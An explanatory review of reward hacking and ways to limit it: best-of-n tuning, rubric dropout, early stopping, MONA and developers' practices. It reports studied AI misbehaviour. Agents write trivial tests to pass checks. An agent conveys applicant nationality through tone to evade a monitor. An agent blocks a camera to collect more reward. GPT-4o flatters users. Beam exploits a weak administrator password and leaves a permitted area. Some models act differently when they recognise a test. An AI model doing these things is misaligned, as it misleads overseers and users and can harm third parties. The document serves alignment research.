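The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded true reward. Suppose an output is good if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and bad otherwise. The selected output is good 40% of the time with a single draw, 61% with best-of-3, 5% with best-of-50 and 99% with best-of-5,000, so the average true reward rises, falls and then rises again. The conclusion holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises, for example if outputs improve up to some rank and get worse above it.

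To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called *HedgeTune*. Developers sample M outputs and record each one's proxy rank u, between 0 and 1, and its score t from an independent evaluator. Best-of-n makes an output of rank u about n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw does, so

estimated true reward at n = (1/M) × Σ t × n × u^(n−1)

HedgeTune searches for the n at which the slope of this curve is zero. It needs the independent evaluator only once, because the same M scores give an estimate for every n.

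The estimate becomes less reliable as n grows, since it depends on fewer and fewer outputs near the top of the ranking. By a standard approximation, M labelled outputs give an estimate about as precise as M × (2n − 1) / n² fresh samples would. For best-of-100, 1,000 labelled outputs are equivalent to about 20 fresh samples. Developers would also benefit from plotting the whole curve, in case it has more than one peak.

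The same approach works for other selection methods. *Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy reward. When λ = 0, the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, samples that many outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If developers first convert the rewards to ranks, the result is almost the optimal policy under a KL penalty. For the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher. Developers can therefore vary μ to approximate the effect of many penalty weights without training a policy for each, and check which value of μ gets the best score from the second evaluator. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson also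 caps how much more likely any output can become, in this case at μ + 1 times its original probability.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring outputs, which it ranked in reverse order. Even when it reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

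They also used Coste and colleagues' data, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and proxy reward models trained on a gold model's preferences. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak, so soft best-of-n could use many candidates without the decline. Optimising for some proxies lowered the true reward from the start, and for these the best setting ignored the proxy. In both experiments, they chose the setting using the same true reward that measured success. The results therefore show what developers could gain with a perfect second evaluator, and a flawed one would do less well.

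### Calibrating with a few hundred labels

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second setting. Their method picks each output with probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^α × e^(β × r(x, y))

The weight β sets how strongly the proxy counts, and α sets how strongly the model's own confidence counts. A small set of questions with known answers determines both. Wang and colleagues regard HedgeTune as essentially the special case in which α is 1 and β can't be negative.

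The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice science questions about images, using a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 63.4% correctly on its own. They paired it with artificial proxies that selected the right answer at rates from 0% to 100%, so following a proxy alone would give accuracy equal to its rate. They chose α and β using 200 questions and measured accuracy on another 4,041.

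When β could not be negative, accuracy fell to the level of the model alone as the proxy got worse. At a proxy accuracy of 40% or below, roughly the rate of random guessing, the HedgeTune-like version set β to zero. So 200 labels were enough to detect that the proxy was useless and stop using it. The method did even better when β could be negative, because it then treated the proxy's endorsement as evidence against an answer.

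Calibration was easy here because each question had at most five possible answers, which left no rare exploits for a search to find, and because the proxy's error rate was the same in calibration and testing. A negative weight would be risky if the errors could change after calibration.

### A stronger judge at checkpoints

Training is harder to tune than selection because the outputs change at every step. One set of labels can't cover the whole run, so developers need to go back to the second evaluator repeatedly. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how this can work at a moderate cost.

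Qwen3 models were trained to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini scored every training output against a rubric, and those scores were the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored each model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's scores were never part of the reward. Sonnet is the stronger judge but costs about 20 times as much, so using it to score every training output would be too expensive.

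In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The policy was worse at step 600 than at step 240. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak near step 200. A fixed bias in either judge could not explain this pattern, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally. A bias that grew as the policy's style changed could explain it, but the answers had also visibly deteriorated. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

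Yang and colleagues used these scores to test *rubric dropout*, a change to the reward that removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. This way, a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

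| Model and criteria dropped | Medical: best checkpoint | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best checkpoint | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 8B, about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, none | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 4B, about 30% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 62.6% | 47.0% |
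| 4B, about 50% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 63.4% | 43.7% |

Dropout reduced the decline after the peak but barely changed the peak itself. In science, it raised the 8B model's late average by up to 7 points. Keeping the best checkpoint from a run without dropout would have added 17 points. Yang and colleagues didn't use the stronger judge to decide when to stop any run, but their records suggest that doing so would have helped more than the change to the reward.

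Other variants showed the same pattern. With dropout rates from 20% to 60% in the medical task, the best checkpoints scored between 30.6% and 31.5%. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, scored 31.0% at its best checkpoint but had the lowest late average, at 27.0%. Dropping similar criteria together rather than independently raised the late averages by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. These methods mainly protect developers who stop optimising too late.

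That protection is still useful because developers may not have a good second evaluator for every task. The gap between runs with and without dropout also persisted when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data. Nearly every configuration ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Developers without a stronger judge might instead use the self-internalisation gap, which comes from the policy's own probabilities, but that measure misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

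### How many bad scores should end a run?

Developers can choose the best checkpoint after a run ends. To save computing time, they need a rule for stopping during the run, when they can't yet tell whether a drop in performance is temporary or lasting.

The rule in *EvalStop* ends a run after the evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint so far. The evidence comes entirely from simulations, which generated artificial curves for 200 jobs at a time. In the main test, 80% of jobs used reinforcement learning from feedback. Of these, 60% were hacking runs, whose evaluation scores peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. The other 40% were healthy and kept improving.

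| Stopping rule | Stopped runs that were hacking | Hacking runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 65% of planned training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| When training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| After two declines in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The two-decline rule suits these curves unusually well because every hacking run had a single peak followed by a steady fall. When the simulator's score noise rose to a standard deviation of 0.12, the rule caught 69.6% of hacking runs and stopped 14.0% of healthy ones.

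The number of declines to wait for depends on how often developers evaluate. The simulated runs had an evaluation after every 15% of training, which left only two or three after a typical peak, so a rule that required four declines almost never stopped a run. The two-decline rule saved about 10% of planned computing time at this frequency, and 24% with an evaluation after every 5% of training.

But frequent evaluation also causes more false alarms. Suppose a healthy run has levelled off, so its scores differ only by random noise. Any three consecutive scores have a 1/6 chance of showing two declines in a row, and over ten evaluations this happens at least once about 77% of the time. With 30 evaluations, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, two declines in a row would be weak evidence of a real decline. To reduce false alarms, developers could wait for more declines, require a minimum drop, or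 average neighbouring scores.

A monitor that looks for direct evidence of hacking can use a similar safeguard. In their study of deliberately biased judges, Wang and colleagues had a monitor read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. They took the earliest suspicious step as the start of hacking only if later steps supported it.

### Choosing a checkpoint is also optimisation

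Even if the second evaluator is kept out of the reward, developers still optimise against it when they use it to choose a checkpoint. Scoring 30 checkpoints and keeping the best is best-of-30 selection against that evaluator. If all 30 are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will overstate the chosen checkpoint's quality by about two points on average. The best-checkpoint figures for rubric dropout have this kind of upward bias, while the late averages largely avoid it.

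*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured the effect of checkpoint selection across 24 training runs on reasoning tasks. Reporting each run's best checkpoint gave scores about 1.7 to 2 points higher than reporting every run at the same training budget. Choosing a different checkpoint for each benchmark added another half a point. Some of this gain may be real, since a run's best checkpoint can be better than its last. But the choice of selection rule also changed the ranking of several methods that were less than a point apart.

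Choosing a checkpoint puts far less optimisation pressure on the stronger judge than training puts on the weaker one. A choice among 30 checkpoints can pass at most log₂ 30, or about 5, bits of information from the stronger judge to the final model. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the weaker judge scored 16 outputs per prompt at every step, or at least 9,600 outputs over 600 steps, and training used those scores to produce new outputs. The stronger judge could only choose among policies that training had produced without it, so a checkpoint could exploit the stronger judge's flaws only by chance or because the weaker judge shared them.

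The pressure grows when developers repeat the process. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 fools the second evaluator into giving it the top score, and that checkpoints are independent. Developers who choose the top scorer from 30 checkpoints will pick one that fooled the evaluator about 3% of the time. If they try 50 training runs and choose among all 1,500 checkpoints, they will do so about 78% of the time. Wahi points out that even a single overall score leaks information if it repeatedly influences what developers select or when they stop. Developers who keep revising the reward until the second evaluator approves are also optimising against that evaluator, by hand.

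A final test that played no part in the choice of checkpoint can measure the remaining bias. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), for example, compared the starting model and five later checkpoints on a development set, chose the one from step 100, and fixed that choice before running the final test.

Wahi adds that new test questions can show whether a policy has memorised particular cases, and a new evaluator whether it has learned to exploit the old one. A final test therefore needs both. It works only once, because if developers respond to a poor result by picking another checkpoint, the test has become part of the selection and they need a new one.

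## How does the combination work on tasks with many steps?

The policies discussed so far mostly give a single answer to a prompt. An AI agent instead takes a series of actions, each in response to the results of earlier ones, and an early action that looks harmless can set up a later hack. For example, an agent that writes both the tests and the code can write correct but trivial tests, then pass them with code that doesn't solve the problem.

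Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that needs at least two actions to earn its high total reward. Their method, also called MONA, combines a limit on how far ahead training optimises with an overseer who judges each action's future usefulness.

### Why long tasks add a problem

Many agents get a reward only when a task ends. Wang and colleagues point out that this leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) also credits the final reward to the actions that led to it, so when a hack succeeds, training also reinforces the actions that prepared for it.

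One reward at the end of a long task gives little indication of which actions helped, so developers often want better ways to assign credit to earlier steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, presents a method for tracing the final reward back to the decisions that mattered. If the final reward is flawed, better tracing could more efficiently reinforce the steps that prepare for a hack.

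*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found that exploit rates generally rose as tasks lengthened from two steps to seven, with the fastest rise in reasoning models trained mainly with RL. Length wasn't the only cause. Rates jumped when tasks reached five steps, and the fifth step was the first that agents couldn't check themselves, because the benchmark marked it against hidden criteria.

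### How MONA changes the objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Let r_t be the reward for the action at step t, in a task that ends at step T. Each method trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

ordinary RL: r_t + expected value of (r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + … + r_T)

MONA: r_t + approval_t

MONA ignores later rewards when training an action, whereas ordinary RL counts them, even if it discounts them. In their place, MONA adds an approval term, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. Developers can implement this by splitting each recorded task into one-step tasks, adding the approval to each reward, and training as usual.

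A KL penalty limits how far the policy's behaviour can move, while MONA limits which rewards can influence an action. An agent trained with MONA can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only the steps that make sense to the overseer.

### A two-step example

The table gives invented rewards for an agent that writes tests in step 1 and code in step 2. The overseer scores the tests and slightly prefers thorough ones. That score serves as both reward and approval.

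| Tests | Step 1: score for the tests | Step 2: reward for passing them | What ordinary RL maximises in step 1 | What MONA maximises in step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Under ordinary RL, the trivial tests score 0.28 higher than the alternative. Under MONA they score 0.02 lower, because the later reward for easy code no longer counts towards the decision about which tests to write. That reward still counts in step 2, when the agent writes the code.

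A slight preference against the trivial tests was enough, so the overseer didn't have to recognise them as part of a hack. Under ordinary RL, the overseer would have to lower the tests' score by more than a further 0.28 to cancel the later gain.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its current action to a reward that training optimises. Under ordinary RL, this includes every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the current state, reward and approval. Because approval is still on the path, the agent can gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

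### Writing tests and code

The first experiment used this kind of coding task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and 649 Python problems for training. The agent wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the same model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote code and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. Both methods used the same rewards, and each was run ten times.

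After about 500 training steps, agents under ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, one agent tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later, these agents settled on code that returned a constant. They earned more measured reward than MONA agents but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. MONA agents also tried the hack during training but didn't learn it.

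In this case, training with MONA lowered the measured reward but improved real performance. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to how much MONA would help a real coding agent.

### Hiding information in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

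| Result, over five runs per method | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for decisions | Close to the maximum of 1 | About 0.4 |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the applicant's nationality | Reward fell sharply | Almost none |

Agents trained with ordinary RL conveyed applicants' nationality through tone. For example, one described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. MONA's lower reward was intended, because agents could earn more than 0.4 only by using nationality.

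In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them. Agents under ordinary RL still conveyed nationality through tone, which suggests that the monitor hadn't caused the concealment. The model probably tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

### Blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks using Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01. The agent is meant to push in only one box, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, which nearly doubles its reward.

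The approval came from a second policy that pushes in only one box. Each action's approval was the reward that this policy would earn from that point on. Blocking the camera brought no extra approval, because the second policy would never use the chance to push in another box.

The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. With accurate approval, agents that optimised one step ahead behaved as intended, while those with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons failed the task, but a range of intermediate horizons gave good results without hacking. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a podcast interview that this range was roughly 5 to 15 steps (Filan, 2025). In a variant where blocking the camera required more boxes, agents began to hack only at longer horizons.

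The researchers also trained neural-network policies. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their published data:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

Heath reran the simpler version without neural networks, but not these longer training runs, so the table isn't an independent replication.

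MONA could also remove a hack that the agent had already learned. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour. A KL penalty towards that starting policy would have pulled the agent back towards hacking.

### Why each half needs the other

Short-horizon optimisation alone can't teach useful preparation. In Camera Dropbox, every move before a box goes in has a reward of −0.01, so an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to approach a box unless the overseer approves. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task. These agents still hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, so poor approval can be less safe than none.

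Approval alone leaves the incentive for multi-step hacks in place. In both language-model experiments, the score for the first step acted as approval, but agents trained with ordinary RL still hacked. Many methods known as *process supervision* have the same weakness. They score each step but still optimise the sum of the scores, so a large reward at the end can outweigh the overseer's objection to an earlier step.

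### What approval can depend on

The separation also fails if approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then using the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. Hacking returned because agents learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model's decision.

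The researchers rank ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Multi-step hacks that approval can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Very few, but the agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Those whose benefit the overseer foresees without noticing the harm |
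| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but the overseer doesn't understand |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the result | Those the overseer might complete without realising |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
| Uses the real outcome | All of them, as in ordinary RL |

The main language-model experiments used the second approach, and the frozen-model test showed how the fourth can fail. The rest of the ranking is a conjecture. Approaches lower in the table allow more inventive strategies, so developers who want better performance have a reason to choose them.

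Heath tested approval from a learned overseer in Camera Dropbox. The approval for an action was one simple classifier's estimate of the probability that it would lead to the intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of the probability that it would lead to hacking. With the best version, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack. Heath trained this version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The second classifier also had to learn to recognise hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to.

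### Objections to MONA

Filan objected that if an overseer scored tests only for correctness, trivial and thorough tests would get the same score, and MONA would do nothing to discourage the trivial ones. Lindner agreed, but expected that the model wouldn't favour trivial tests to begin with. He added that the model scoring the tests seemed to give thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. That tendency probably explains part of MONA's success in the experiment. Lindner argued that human overseers would have a similar tendency, because preparation for a hack tends to look strange.

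Filan also raised an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer can be fooled by imagining the future. Suppose an agent proposes a company structure that will make large profits through fraud. If the overseer foresees the profits but not the fraud and approves the proposal, the agent is rewarded for the first step of the hack. Lindner accepted that this would defeat MONA but thought it unlikely, because an overseer who doesn't understand a hack usually won't foresee its benefits either. The risk is greater with a prediction market, because traders may foresee the benefits without explaining where they come from.

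Hacks that need only one step remain possible. In the coding experiment, agents sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA has no effect on this, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend the method in their blog post *MONA* on the assumptions that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that single-step hacks usually do less harm.

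A reader of the post asked whether agents would learn to impress the overseer. Shah replied that on an everyday computer task, such as booking a restaurant, the agent could correct a wrongly approved click with its next action. He also suggested letting the overseer see each action's immediate result. His answers apply to fairly weak agents whose mistakes are easy to reverse. For more capable agents, another reply proposed having AI systems debate each step before a human or a trained judge evaluates it, and marking down steps the human can't understand.

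Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a related problem in text versions of simple grid worlds. Language models earned high observed rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives, even before further training. RL widened the gap because the models settled on strategies with quick rewards before they discovered safer ones. Since these shortcuts earn reward immediately, MONA would help only if the overseer's approval counted against them.

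A longer horizon does not always improve performance. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path and earns 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, chooses the second path and earns −91. A short-sighted agent could reach a long-term hack in the same way, if each step towards it happened to look best. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that MONA removes the incentive to set up later hacks, not that none will occur.

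### How much performance does MONA give up?

MONA's performance depends on how well the overseer can recognise good actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, an ideal MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. The agent can do better because recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of it. In both language-model experiments, the MONA-trained model earned more true reward than the untrained model, even though the overseer was a copy of the untrained model.

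MONA is unlikely to teach a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. The researchers cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that at first looked like a blunder. Filan questioned the example because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement, then measuring how far the program could surpass the amateur.

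Developers must also decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggested using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause catastrophic harm. For a research task, an overseer might assess the agent's approach after an hour instead of the final result after a day. Longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good strategies, but also more ways to hack the reward within a single step.

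Each step needs its own approval, which may be expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that frequent feedback helps but that annotating every task costs too much. Lindner also considers approval expensive, though in some experiments MONA made exploration more efficient by reinforcing good first steps early.

The researchers had hoped to test MONA on more realistic tasks, but when they began, multi-step RL with language models worked too poorly. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect hacks and fix them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes even when told not to. This strengthens the case for testing MONA on realistic tasks, although one of the report's main examples, hard-coding solutions to tests, is a single-step hack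 that MONA wouldn't prevent.

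## What do AI developers combine in practice, and what does it cost?

Published training reports suggest that developers choose their defences according to where the reward comes from. They usually keep a KL penalty when they use a learned reward model, but when a program can check the answer, many now drop the penalty and rely on better tests and on judges that look for hacks.

### The KL penalty in practice

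Developers can keep the penalty's weight β constant or adjust it during training. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the method in the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. The researchers chose a target KL divergence and repeatedly updated β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 10 and the divergence is 12, β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates. This method holds the policy to a KL budget, which makes runs easier to compare. But in the earlier worked example, a fixed budget preserved less of a check's benefit than a fixed β. According to Lambert, developers now mostly use a small constant β, or no penalty in many recipes with rule-based rewards.

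### Why some developers dropped the penalty

The most common reason for removing the penalty is faster learning. In *MiMo* (2025), the developers of a reasoning model removed it to let the policy improve further and found that training stayed stable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and cites GLM-4.5 as one precedent. The Olmo developers wanted less restricted updates and found that removing the penalty did not cause overoptimisation or instability.

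Lambert gives two examples from 2026. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also helped train TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. In that training, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out.

Another reason is limited GPU memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths questions, was trained on two H100 GPUs, which could not hold both the policy and a reference model.

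Developers also trust rule-based rewards more than reward models, which Lambert argues are much more prone to overoptimisation. Lambert's claim is plausible when a program compares a maths answer with a known solution, but less so when a coding agent can tamper with its tests, as in Countdown-Code. A KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking there, so dropping the penalty may remove little protection on such tasks.

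Reinforcement learning may also limit drift without a penalty for it. Lambert cites research showing that reinforcement learning tends to find policies close to the starting policy among those that solve a new task. This helps a model keep its existing skills, but the closest high-scoring policy could still be one that hacks the reward.

### Limiting each update

Agents' tasks can take so long that the policy changes before training uses the results. Developers therefore increasingly limit a different kind of drift, between the policy that produced an output and the policy they are updating. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 ignore updates from tokens whose probability has changed too much between the two policies.

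Removing this kind of limit can harm training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes experiments that trained models from scratch and gave a reward only at the end of each task. GRPO worked with a penalty on drift from the policy that had generated the outputs, but without the penalty its error increased during training.

Limiting each update doesn't limit the total drift, as with repeated rounds of training. If each update raises the odds of a hack by 1%, a thousand updates multiply those odds by about 21,000.

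### Beam's tests and judges

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail the checks used in a large training run. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. Its reinforcement learning used a method similar to GRPO, and the report mentions no KL penalty towards a reference policy. Reflection measured the divergence between the policy that generated outputs and the policy being trained, but only as a diagnostic.

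On software tasks, Reflection protected the reward in four steps:

1. It removed later commits and leftover files from each code repository, so that the model could not find the reference solution there.
2. It ran the tests in a separate environment, so that changes to the model's own workspace could not directly affect them.
3. If a submission passed, an LLM judge examined it for signs of hacking.
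4. If the judge flagged it, the submission got no credit for correctness and earned the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length.

Because the judge reads only passing submissions, it costs less to run and cannot penalise an honest attempt that fails. As before, p is the honest success rate and d the share of hacks caught, but f is now the share of honest passes wrongly flagged. If length costs are equal and every undetected hack passes, honest work pays better when

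p × (1 − f) > 1 − d

With d = 90% and f = 5%, honest work needs a success rate above about 10.5%. Under the earlier rule, which also penalised honest failures that the monitor flagged, the threshold would be 15%.

Reflection updated the judge's instructions during the run as the model discovered new hacks. It also monitored the model's reasoning for intentions to hack, but kept this signal out of the reward, which avoids directly training the model to evade the monitor.

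Reflection did much of the work before training. It started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million, selected for quality and difficulty. For coding tasks, an AI agent tried to write wrong or incomplete solutions that would still pass the tests. For professional tasks, one judge applied the rubric and another assessed whether the work achieved its real purpose. Disagreement between the judges pointed to tasks that a model might exploit.

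Some tasks needed two checks because one was too easy to satisfy. When only a program checked whether the model had followed formatting instructions, the model learned to avoid doing the underlying task. Reflection then required each response to pass both the program's check and a judge's check that it had addressed the user's request.

### Beam's reward model and human labels

Beam's conversation training relied on a reward model, and overoptimisation did occur. In the first version of the recipe, scores on a separate evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. Scores levelled off early in the second version and rose throughout training in the final one.

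The improvements included stronger judges, better answers for the policy to compete against, and fixes for particular hacks. Reflection subtracted a length penalty because the reward model favoured long answers. It also added two graders, one to flag unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and one to flag withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals. Reflection weighted each grader's flags according to their precision against human labels.

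Reflection limited optimisation by keeping these runs shorter and having people evaluate the model every two weeks. Each evaluation covered 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators judging each pair of responses. The results showed that annotators cared most about completeness at first, but gave more weight to focus as the model improved. A judge calibrated only on early outputs could have kept rewarding extra content after people stopped wanting it.

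Reflection also tried to predict which behaviours training would reinforce. It sampled a few dozen groups of answers before training and measured two quantities: the share π of answers with a given behaviour, and the behaviour's reward advantage g over the alternatives. The prediction was

growth in the log odds of the behaviour ∝ g × π × (1 − π)

If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 1% of answers initially grows about 25 times more slowly by this measure than one that appears in 50%. A related formula's predictions of overall reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Reflection used predictions like these to change rewards before unwanted habits, such as excessive formatting, could spread. However, a few dozen groups would probably contain no examples of a very rare hack.

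In the last stage, a new model learned to imitate separate teacher models for agent tasks and conversation. Training minimised its KL divergence from the teachers and used no external reward, so it had no new reward to exploit, but it could still copy their reward hacks.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through several checks.

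The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user ratings put it 3 points above. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the flattering answer loses by 0.6 points. If they make up 30%, it wins by 0.2 points.

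| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable measurements over the testers' subjective concerns, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative.

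The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that won approval by agreeing with people could do well on both. The expert testers' evidence was more independent, but their concerns didn't block the release. OpenAI doesn't mention a KL penalty or any other optimisation limit in its account, so we can't tell from this episode whether a tighter limit would have helped.

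### How often do current models hack?

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give these results:

| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
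| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the low rates could matter in everyday use. If they held outside the benchmark, an agent with 100 similar opportunities to hack each day would do so about once a day at a rate of 0.8% and about four times a day at 4.1%.

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai (which makes GLM-5) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi K3) were among the worst. We can't tell from this ranking whether the missing KL penalties explain Z.ai's and Moonshot's results, because the developers' models also differ in size, training data, tasks, rewards and judges. To isolate the effect of any one method, researchers would have to train the same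 model with and without it.

The rates also depend on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 earlier models. Gray Swan's tests of Beam, which Reflection published in its technical report, show how much the situation matters even for a single model:

| Opportunity to hack | Episodes in which Beam did so |
|---|---|
| Adopt an insecure fix that passes the tests | 6 of 44 |
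| Exploit a weak administrator password, harming third parties | 3 of 5 |
| Leave the permitted area in a security exercise that was solvable within it | 0 of 5 |
| Leave the permitted area when the exercise was unsolvable within it | 4 of 5 |

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore understate how often it hacks in ordinary use.

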